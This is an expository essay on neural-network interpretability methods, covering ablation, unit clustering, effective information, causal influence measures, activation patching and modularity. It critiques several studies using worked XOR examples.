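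Amjad and colleagues argue that Simpson's paradox reconciles their results with those of Morcos and colleagues. It explains the rankings of whole networks well, but it can't be the full explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also computed the correlation with selectivity separately for each layer on CIFAR-10 and found that the early layers produced most of the negative trend. Combining data from different layers cannot create a trend inside a single layer. Either of two differences between the studies could account for the conflict. Morcos and colleagues normally used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, a setting where Amjad and colleagues' results became inconclusive, and they removed channels individually instead of cumulatively.

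Whether a node matters also depends on which output is measured, since a channel can have little effect on a network's overall accuracy but be crucial for recognising one kind of scene. Amjad and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on AlexNet, an older image classifier. Removing individual channels had little effect on overall accuracy, but removing the ten most informative channels for one class from the fifth convolutional layer lowered that class's detection probability by more than 40% on average.

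### How far ablation can be trusted

Ablation also has problems that apply to both of these studies. One is that it can put the network in a state that no input would produce. In the larger XOR network, fixing A at 0 lowers accuracy to 75%, while fixing A at 1 lowers it to 50% because the network then always answers 1. The drop in accuracy is therefore 25 or 50 percentage points, depending on an arbitrary choice of value. Fixing A at 1 also means that the input 01 makes both A and B equal 1, which never happens in normal operation. Part of the drop comes from this unusual value, not from the loss of what A contributes.

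Morcos and colleagues raised this problem and compared fixing a node at zero with fixing it at its average activation. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, fixing channels at zero did much less damage. This may be because a ReLU node can be at exactly zero for many inputs and seldom near its average. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce the difference in general. Zero did less damage in ReLU networks trained with dropout, which often sets nodes to zero during training, but the average sometimes did less damage in networks trained with a penalty on large weights. They used zero in their main experiments, so some of those curves would look different with the average.

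The other problem is that some nodes can substitute for others. Removing E has no effect because F is still there, so a researcher who tested nodes one at a time would conclude that E, F and G are equally useless, when only G is. Amjad and colleagues cite experiments by Meyes and colleagues in which removing two nodes together often did more damage than the combined damage from removing each alone, as one would expect if the nodes were partial substitutes.

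Removing nodes in groups helps, but testing every group is impractical. A layer of 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ possible groups, while a cumulative ablation tests one sequence of 100 groups. How early it removes both nodes in a pair of exact copies depends on the ranking. Exact copies have identical mutual information, so ranking by mutual information would place them side by side and the ablation would remove them one after the other, which makes it fairly good at exposing them.

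These objections weaken some ablation results more than others. If accuracy drops when a node is fixed at a value it often takes, the output almost certainly depends on that node, even if the size of the drop is debatable. If accuracy doesn't change, the node may be idle, or another node may make up for its loss. Even a perfect measurement of mutual information can't distinguish E from G, because it doesn't include the outgoing weights.

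### Grouping nodes by what drives them and by what they drive

One can avoid unusual states by making very small changes and following their effects through the network. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, used this idea to ask whether nodes that respond alike also act alike. They trained more than 300 fully connected networks on MNIST and measured the similarity of every pair of nodes in each hidden layer in four ways:

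| Measure | Two nodes are similar if | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Their activations vary together across images | Upstream |
| Input sensitivity | The same small changes to an image affect both | Upstream |
| Output sensitivity | Small changes to either affect the network's final scores in the same way | Downstream |
| Second derivative of the loss | The effect of changing one on the loss depends on the value of the other | Downstream |

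Each measure had a raw and a normalised version, making eight versions in total. For each version, they sorted a layer's nodes into the groups that maximised modularity, so that nodes were similar within a group and dissimilar between groups. They then compared the groupings.

Lange and colleagues had expected all the measures to give much the same groups. Upstream measures usually agreed well with one another, as did downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. The paper shows agreement as coloured grids without stating the values, so it is hard to be more exact. The split also appeared in wider and deeper networks. It remained when Lange and colleagues tested whether groups found with one measure also scored well on another. This test guards against the possibility that several different groupings are about equally good.

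The copies of X1 and X2 show how such a split can arise. Their activations are independent and they respond to different inputs, so both upstream measures give them a similarity of zero. But whenever the label is 1, a small change to one copy has exactly the opposite effect on the output from the same change to the other. Lange and colleagues ignore the sign of the effect, so the normalised output sensitivity gives the pair the highest possible similarity.

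Training brought the two families of measures slightly closer together than they were in networks with random weights. It also produced most of the agreement among the upstream measures, whereas much of the agreement among the downstream ones existed before training. Dropout made the groups much more distinct, especially by the upstream measures, and Lange and colleagues concluded that it pushes nodes in the same group towards being near-copies of one another. Networks trained with dropout are therefore likely to contain many pairs like E and F, and ablating one node at a time would miss their importance.

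This is indirect evidence about mutual information, because none of the four measures is mutual information or involves removing a node. Covariance misses nonlinear relationships, and a derivative describes only small changes. For example, E and F each clearly affect the output node's sum, even though removing either one changes none of the answers. All the networks were also fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits. Lange and colleagues think it plausible that what affects a node and what the node affects will correspond more closely in larger models and on tasks with more structure.

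## Measuring the wiring by perturbing the network

When researchers remove or nudge a node, the network is usually processing its ordinary data. Marrow and colleagues instead forced a layer into random states and measured how much of that randomness reached the next layer. The result, effective information, depends on the weights, the activation function and some choices by the researcher, but not on any images or labels.

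### The argument for leaving out the data

Their case for doing this has four steps:

1. The mutual information between nodes and data depends on how often each input occurs, so it changes when the dataset changes.
2. Generalisation concerns performance on other data, including data that nobody has collected or even defined yet.
3. Explaining generalisation therefore requires something that stays the same across datasets.
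4. The wiring stays the same, because it consists of the connections and of the rule by which each node responds to them.

In the XOR network, keeping X2 at 0 left node B with no information, although no weight had changed. Only the inputs (0,0) and (1,0) then occur, so the hidden layer has two states. If both inputs are equally common, I(X;T) falls from 1.5 bits to 1.

The weak point is the link between generalisation and wiring, which Marrow and colleagues treat as true by definition. Suppose we permanently remove B from the XOR network. The remaining network is right every time on new examples in which X2 is always 0, but only 75% of the time on new examples from all four inputs. The wiring is identical in both tests and determines the answer to each input, but generalisation also depends on how often each input occurs in the new data.

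Even if generalisation depended only on the wiring, it might not depend on a particular summary of the wiring, such as effective information. Effective information does not use the labels. Changing the output from A + B to 1 − (A + B) makes every answer wrong but leaves the effective information of every layer unchanged.

### Random states in, information out

In causal analysis, the notation do(L = s) means that somebody forces L into the state s instead of waiting for it to occur. Marrow and colleagues apply this to a whole layer L₁. They set all its nodes at once, drawing each activation independently and uniformly from its range, and then measure the mutual information with the next layer, L₂:

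EI(L₁ → L₂) = I(L₁; L₂) under do(L₁ = H^max),

where H^max stands for the distribution with the highest entropy. The measure is older than its use on deep networks. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), which uses it to compare descriptions of a system at different scales, traces it to work by Tononi in 2001 and by Tononi and Sporns in 2003.

With data, two nodes can share information simply because the same image feature drives both. Independent noise avoids this problem because it has no common cause with L₂, so any information L₂ carries about it must have come through the connections.

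For the XOR network, let each node take only the values 0 and 1. The noise makes the four input states equally likely, as they are in the full dataset, so the effective information from X to T is also 1.5 bits. Unlike I(X;T), it stays the same when the dataset shrinks:

| | All four inputs occur | Only (0,0) and (1,0) occur |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T) | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| I(B;Y) | 0.311 bits | 0 bits |
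| Effective information from X to T | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits |

Real activations are continuous, so Marrow and colleagues bin them in both layers and calculate the mutual information from a large histogram of the binned states.

For a single connection between two nodes, the result first rises with the weight and then falls. A very small weight hardly transmits the noise, while a very large one drives a sigmoid node close to 1 for most inputs. The result peaks at a weight of e (about 2.72) for the sigmoid, coth(1) (about 1.31) for tanh and 1 for the ReLU. Marrow and colleagues infer that the most important weights in a network may not be the largest ones.

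### Sensitivity minus degeneracy

Connections can also interfere with one another, and a layer's effective information mixes this interference with the strength of the individual connections. To separate the two, Marrow and colleagues define sensitivity as the sum, over every pair of nodes i in L₁ and j in L₂, of the mutual information between them when only i is random and all the other nodes in L₁ are set to 0. Degeneracy is what the overlap between connections then costs:

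degeneracy = sensitivity − EI.

In the XOR network, X1 fully determines A when X2 is 0, which adds 1 bit to the sensitivity. X2 likewise determines B when X1 is 0, which adds another bit. The other two connections are negative and add nothing, because a ReLU node that receives only a negative input stays at zero. Sensitivity is therefore 2 bits and degeneracy is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits, which equals the half bit the layer loses by merging 00 and 11.

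The sensitivity of single connections already distinguishes nodes that mutual information with the label can't. In the larger XOR network, nodes E and G have identical activations, but G's outgoing weight is zero. The connection from E to the output has a sensitivity of 1 bit, and the one from G has a sensitivity of zero.

The decomposition isn't always this well behaved. Suppose one binary node feeds two others that simply copy it. Each connection transmits 1 bit, so sensitivity is 2 bits, while effective information is 1 bit. That makes degeneracy 1 bit, although anyone could reconstruct the original node perfectly from either copy. Marrow and colleagues describe degeneracy as the difficulty of such a reconstruction, but their formula also counts harmless duplication. The difference can even be negative. A node that computes X1 AND X2 doesn't respond to either input while the other is 0,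 so its sensitivity is zero, but its effective information is 0.811 bits. (This node needs an added constant, which they left out of their networks.)

They also define a measure of joint effects, which is the effective information of the whole layer minus the sum of the mutual information for every pair of nodes, this time with all of L₁ random. In the XOR network each of the four pairs has 0.311 bits, which leaves 1.5 − 1.245 = 0.255 bits that the pairwise sum does not account for.

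### Training on Iris and a reduced MNIST

Marrow and colleagues tracked these quantities during training on two small tasks. For Iris, a standard dataset for classifying flowers into three species from four measurements, they used networks with layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 nodes. For MNIST, they shrank the images from 28 × 28 pixels to 5 × 5 and kept only the digits 0 to 4, so that they could use networks with layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 nodes. In the main experiments, they trained networks of sigmoid nodes three times per task from different starting weights, for 4,000 epochs on Iris and 500 on MNIST. They used 10 million noise samples for each measurement of effective information.

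Effective information changed most where the loss fell most steeply. They judged this by eye and gave no statistic. Networks with tanh and ReLU nodes behaved similarly on the reduced MNIST task, though they differed in the details.

They also plotted each layer's sensitivity against its degeneracy, in what they call the causal plane. In many hidden and output layers, sensitivity rose first and degeneracy later. The layers of the MNIST networks moved further across the plane than those of the Iris networks, ended up further apart, and developed larger joint effects. An MNIST network with one hidden layer moved a good deal, but the hidden layers of one with five barely moved. Both networks were as accurate as the original.

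From this they conjectured that layers take on different roles to suit the task, and that this differentiation may help a network generalise. The experiments don't test the second conjecture, because they don't compare networks that generalise well with networks that generalise badly. It is also weakened by the finding that effective information was generally flat when the networks began to overfit and their performance on test data diverged from their performance on training data. Marrow and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the wiring had settled once the network fitted its task. But generalisation was still changing, so effective information almost certainly wasn't tracking it.

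The contrast between the tasks is also hard to interpret because the networks differed in width as well as task. Marrow and colleagues take little movement in the plane as a sign that a layer of the five-layer network is redundant, but a layer that barely moves can still be necessary, since everything the output receives passes through all five hidden layers.

### States that no input produces

Like ablation, uniform noise can put a layer in states that no input produces. In the XOR network, A and B are never both 1, but noise in the hidden layer produces that state a quarter of the time. The sum A + B can then be 0, 1 or 2, so the effective information from the hidden layer to the output is 1.5 bits, whereas the output carries only 1 bit on real inputs.

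The distortion can be much worse, as in a network that copies one binary input into two nodes and outputs the difference between them. Each step transmits noise well, with effective information of 1 bit for the first step and 1.5 bits for the second. But the network's output is 0 for every input, so it carries no information about the input.

Marrow and colleagues defend uniform noise on the grounds that it samples a layer's possible states without bias and reflects how the network transmits data unlike its training data. This is fair for the input layer, since someone could give a network an image of random static. It works less well for a hidden layer, where noise can produce states that no input can. In the copying network, for example, no binary input makes the two copies differ.

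*Causal Emergence* (2022) raises related problems with effective information as a general measure of causation. It examines the account in *When the map is better than the territory*, which allows a system's states to be merged into coarser ones if this raises effective information. *Causal Emergence* shows that interventions on the merged states can be seriously ambiguous, and that the result depends on whether one merges states before or after leaving out intermediate steps. It attributes both problems to the use of averages and a maximum-entropy distribution.

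Binned activations can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a bin covers the values from 0.25 to 0.5 and the next node responds only to values above 0.4. Setting the first node to this bin then affects the next node 40% of the time, but that percentage depends on the assumption that all values in the bin are equally likely.

*Consilience in Causation* (2025) discusses this kind of criticism and compares three distributions that a researcher could use for interventions:

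| Distribution | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own long-run behaviour | Every state really occurs | Ignores what would have happened otherwise; a system that always settles into one state has no causation at all |
| Uniform over all states | Covers every alternative and breaks common causes | Expensive for large systems; gives remote possibilities the same weight as likely ones |
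| Uniform over states close to the present one | Avoids many absurd cases | Nobody knows how close is close enough |

The paper illustrates the second drawback with a plant that dies because a friend forgot to water it. The Queen of England didn't water it either, and if every possible intervention counts equally, she is as much to blame as the friend. According to the paper, uniform noise is reasonable when the model already contains only relevant alternatives, as with a set of logic gates or neuronal connections. Limiting each node in a trained layer to a sensible range isn't enough to meet this condition, because combinations of sensible values can still be impossible, as the copying network shows.

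In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) also acknowledges the criticism of the uniform distribution. The new theory replaces effective information as its starting point with measures of how sufficient and how necessary each cause is for its effect, but it still gives every state of the system equal weight when calculating these measures.

### Bins, ranges and layer width

The value of 1.5 bits for the XOR network is exact only because its nodes take two values. With continuous activations, the value of effective information depends on the bins, as it does for I(X;T).

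Marrow and colleagues say that effective information converges given enough noise and enough bins, and that this contradicts the idea that mutual information in a deterministic network is always infinite. Yet they also report that the number of bins sets the height of their single-connection curves, so those values don't converge as the bins shrink. Their best evidence for convergence comes from a layer with 30 nodes on each side, where the sum over pairs of nodes was about the same for any sufficiently large number of bins. This is because, when all 30 inputs are random, the other 29 act as noise on any single pair, which keeps its mutual information finite. The layer as a whole has no such outside noise. Their claim that the shapes of the curves stay the same for different numbers of bins is better supported, and it is enough for comparisons made with fixed bins.

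The range also matters, at least for activation functions without an upper limit. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) points out that a uniform distribution over an infinite space doesn't exist, so it draws each variable from an interval whose width L the researcher has to choose.

The ReLU's peak at a weight of 1 probably comes from such a choice. A ReLU doesn't saturate at high values, so only a limit on the measured range can make the curve fall. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 1, and we divide outputs from 0 to 1 into eight bins and put anything higher in the top bin. A weight of 1 then gives 3 bits and a weight of 2 gives about 1.7. If the output bins run from 0 to 2 instead, a weight of 2 gives 3 bits and a weight of 1 gives only 2. The "most informative" ReLU weight therefore depends on the output range. With fixed ranges, rescaling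 a ReLU node's weights can also change effective information without changing the network's answers, a weakness it shares with binned estimates of I(X;T).

The amount of computation needed also limits the method. With eight bins per node, two layers of six nodes have 8¹² joint states, or about 69 billion. In tests on layers up to this width, the estimate of effective information first rose with the number of samples, then fell, and levelled off by 10 million samples.

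Ten million samples can't be enough for the first layer of the MNIST networks, which has 25 input nodes. Even two bins per node would give 33.5 million input states, so most samples would be the only one in their state. The histogram then can't measure how much the output varies within an input state, and the estimate comes out close to the entropy of the binned outputs, its maximum possible value. The estimate can still level off as samples accumulate, so levelling off would not rule out this error. The same error would inflate the joint effects reported for that layer.

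For wider layers, Marrow and colleagues suggest summing the mutual information over pairs of nodes, which needs only one small histogram per pair. They measured this sum with up to 2 million samples, fitted a curve and extrapolated it. But the sum leaves out the joint effects of nodes, so it is zero for a node that directly computes the XOR of two random bits.

### Potential influence and actual influence

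Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, offer a standard for judging measures like this one. They propose five postulates for the strength of a causal connection, while allowing that a reasonable measure need not satisfy them all. In simplified form:

- If a set of connections has zero strength, the causal model must still fit the data after someone removes them.
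- If X affects Y and nothing else links the two, the strength is I(X;Y).
- The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how those causes are distributed.
- The strength is at least the mutual information between X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of connections has zero strength, so does every part of it.

Effective information conflicts with the second postulate whenever the data are not uniform. When only (0,0) and (1,0) occur, I(X;T) is 1 bit and effective information is 1.5 bits. No adjustment to effective information could fix this, because I(X;T) changes with the dataset and Marrow and colleagues want a measure that is independent of the dataset.

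Janzing and colleagues distinguish factual influence, which I(X;Y) measures, from potential influence. They suggest measuring potential influence by channel capacity, the highest mutual information that any input distribution could produce. They prefer factual influence because channel capacity can depend on inputs that rarely or never occur, whose effects are hard to estimate from data. The XOR network's first step has a capacity of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which it reaches when the three hidden states are equally common. Its effective information is 1.5 bits, so effective information measures neither the influence in a given dataset nor the largest influence possible.

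Sensitivity fails the first postulate. It gives the connections from X2 to A and from X1 to B a strength of zero. If we removed them, A would copy X1 and B would copy X2, and the output for (1,1) would be 2 instead of 0.

Janzing and colleagues' own measure cuts a connection and feeds the loose end with random values drawn from the sender's usual distribution, independently of everything else. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut. They compare this to handing out a vaccine at random while keeping the number of vaccinated people the same, to see how much depends on who gets it. For the XOR network's first step, the two approaches give:

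| Connection | Sensitivity | Strength after cutting, all four inputs | Strength after cutting, only (0,0) and (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 to A | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| X2 to A | 0 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| X1 to B | 0 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| X2 to B | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |

With the full dataset, cutting treats all four connections alike, which matches the symmetry of the network. With the reduced dataset, three of them appear idle, just as node B does under mutual information. Cutting is easy to do in a neural network because it only requires shuffling one node's activations between examples before they reach the next node. However, in a deterministic network with continuous activations, the divergence is usually infinite, so a researcher would again need bins or noise.

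### Replacing activations with those from another input

A single number per layer also can't show what the layer computes. Suppose we replace A and B with two nodes, one that computes X1 AND X2 and one that computes X1 AND NOT X2. The new layer also has three states and an effective information of 1.5 bits. But it merges 00 with 01, which have different labels, so later layers can classify at most 75% of the inputs correctly, compared with 100% for the original layer.

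Activation patching is a more targeted intervention that researchers use widely on language models. The researcher records some of the network's activations on one input, then runs the network on a second input and replaces the normal activations with the recorded ones. If the output changes towards the answer for the first input, the replaced nodes carry at least some of what distinguishes the two inputs, and the output depends on it.

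In the XOR network, the input (1,0) gives A = 1 and an output of 1, while (0,0) gives A = 0 and an output of 0. Inserting A = 1 into the run on (0,0) changes the output to 1. Inserting B changes nothing, because B is 0 in both runs. For the pair (0,1) and (0,0), the roles of A and B are reversed. Patching therefore shows which node accounts for the difference in output between two particular inputs, which can't be determined from the layer's 1.5 bits.

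Patching can also find dependence that ablation misses. In the larger XOR network, fixing E at 0 had no effect because its duplicate F compensated. But inserting E = 1 into a run whose answer is 0 raises the output node's sum above its threshold and changes the answer. Doing the same with G has no effect. The reverse patch, E = 0 in a run whose answer is 1, changes nothing, so a researcher needs to try both directions.

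Patching inserts only values that the node takes on some input, which improves on uniform noise, but the resulting combination of node values may still be one that no input produces. For example, inserting A = 1 into the run on (0,1) makes both hidden nodes 1, the same unnatural state that fixing A at 1 produced. Because patching starts from actual inputs, its results also depend on which inputs the researcher chooses. If only (0,0) and (1,0) were available, no patch would reveal what B does.

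The number of possible patches grows quickly with network size, which is one reason to want networks that divide into separate parts. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, found that splitting a CIFAR-10 network into such parts shrank its circuits, the subnetworks that each perform a particular function. They expect smaller circuits to make patching more tractable.

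### Measuring modularity

One can also define a network's modularity by how much information its groups of nodes exchange. Mutual information on ordinary data is a poor measure of this exchange. Suppose a network uses one set of nodes to count the ducks in a photograph and a separate set to count the shadows. If ducks cast many of the shadows, the two sets will have high mutual information even though no information passes between them.

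One proposal combines mutual information with causal inference to deal with this. To measure what node B sends to node C, a researcher first runs the network on its data and records how often B takes each value. The next step is to run the data again while setting B to values drawn from that same distribution, but independently of the input. The information exchanged is

Σ P(b) P(c | do(b)) log₂ [ P(c | do(b)) / P(c) ].

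Researchers could apply this to groups of nodes to look for the division with the least exchange, and compare that minimum with the average over all possible divisions. The proposal keeps each node's distribution, so it avoids the arbitrary ranges of effective information. But when it appeared, it had been tested only in a thought experiment with coin tosses, and trying every division of a realistic network would take far too much computation.

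XOR is also a counterexample to this formula. If we set the copy of X1 in the larger XOR network to 0 or to 1, the output is still 1 for half of the inputs, because X2 is a fair coin. So P(c | do(b)) equals P(c), and the formula gives zero bits for a node that the output depends on completely. Janzing and colleagues had used an XOR example against information flow, an earlier measure with almost the same formula. Holding X2 fixed while changing the copy of X1 corrects the result to 1 bit, but in a large network it is rarely obvious which other nodes to hold fixed.

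Golechha and colleagues chose a simpler measure, partly because gradient descent can't optimise measures based on conditional entropy. Their clusterability score is the share of a layer's squared weights that connect nodes in the same cluster. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network divided into two clusters scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. When they added the score to the training objective, the networks' clusters became much more separate. Like effective information with fixed ranges, the score depends on how we scale a ReLU node's weights.

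They also tested what the clusters did by switching off one of the four at a time, or all but one. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was enough to recognise trucks, and without it the network could no longer recognise them. But clusters also specialised in particular classes in networks trained without the modularity term. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster usually couldn't make the right prediction alone, whether or not training had encouraged modularity. When they trained another language model, Gemma, on chemistry problems, its clusters hardly specialised by topic, with or without the modularity term. Separating the weights made the clusters more independent of one another but didn't make their functions more distinct.
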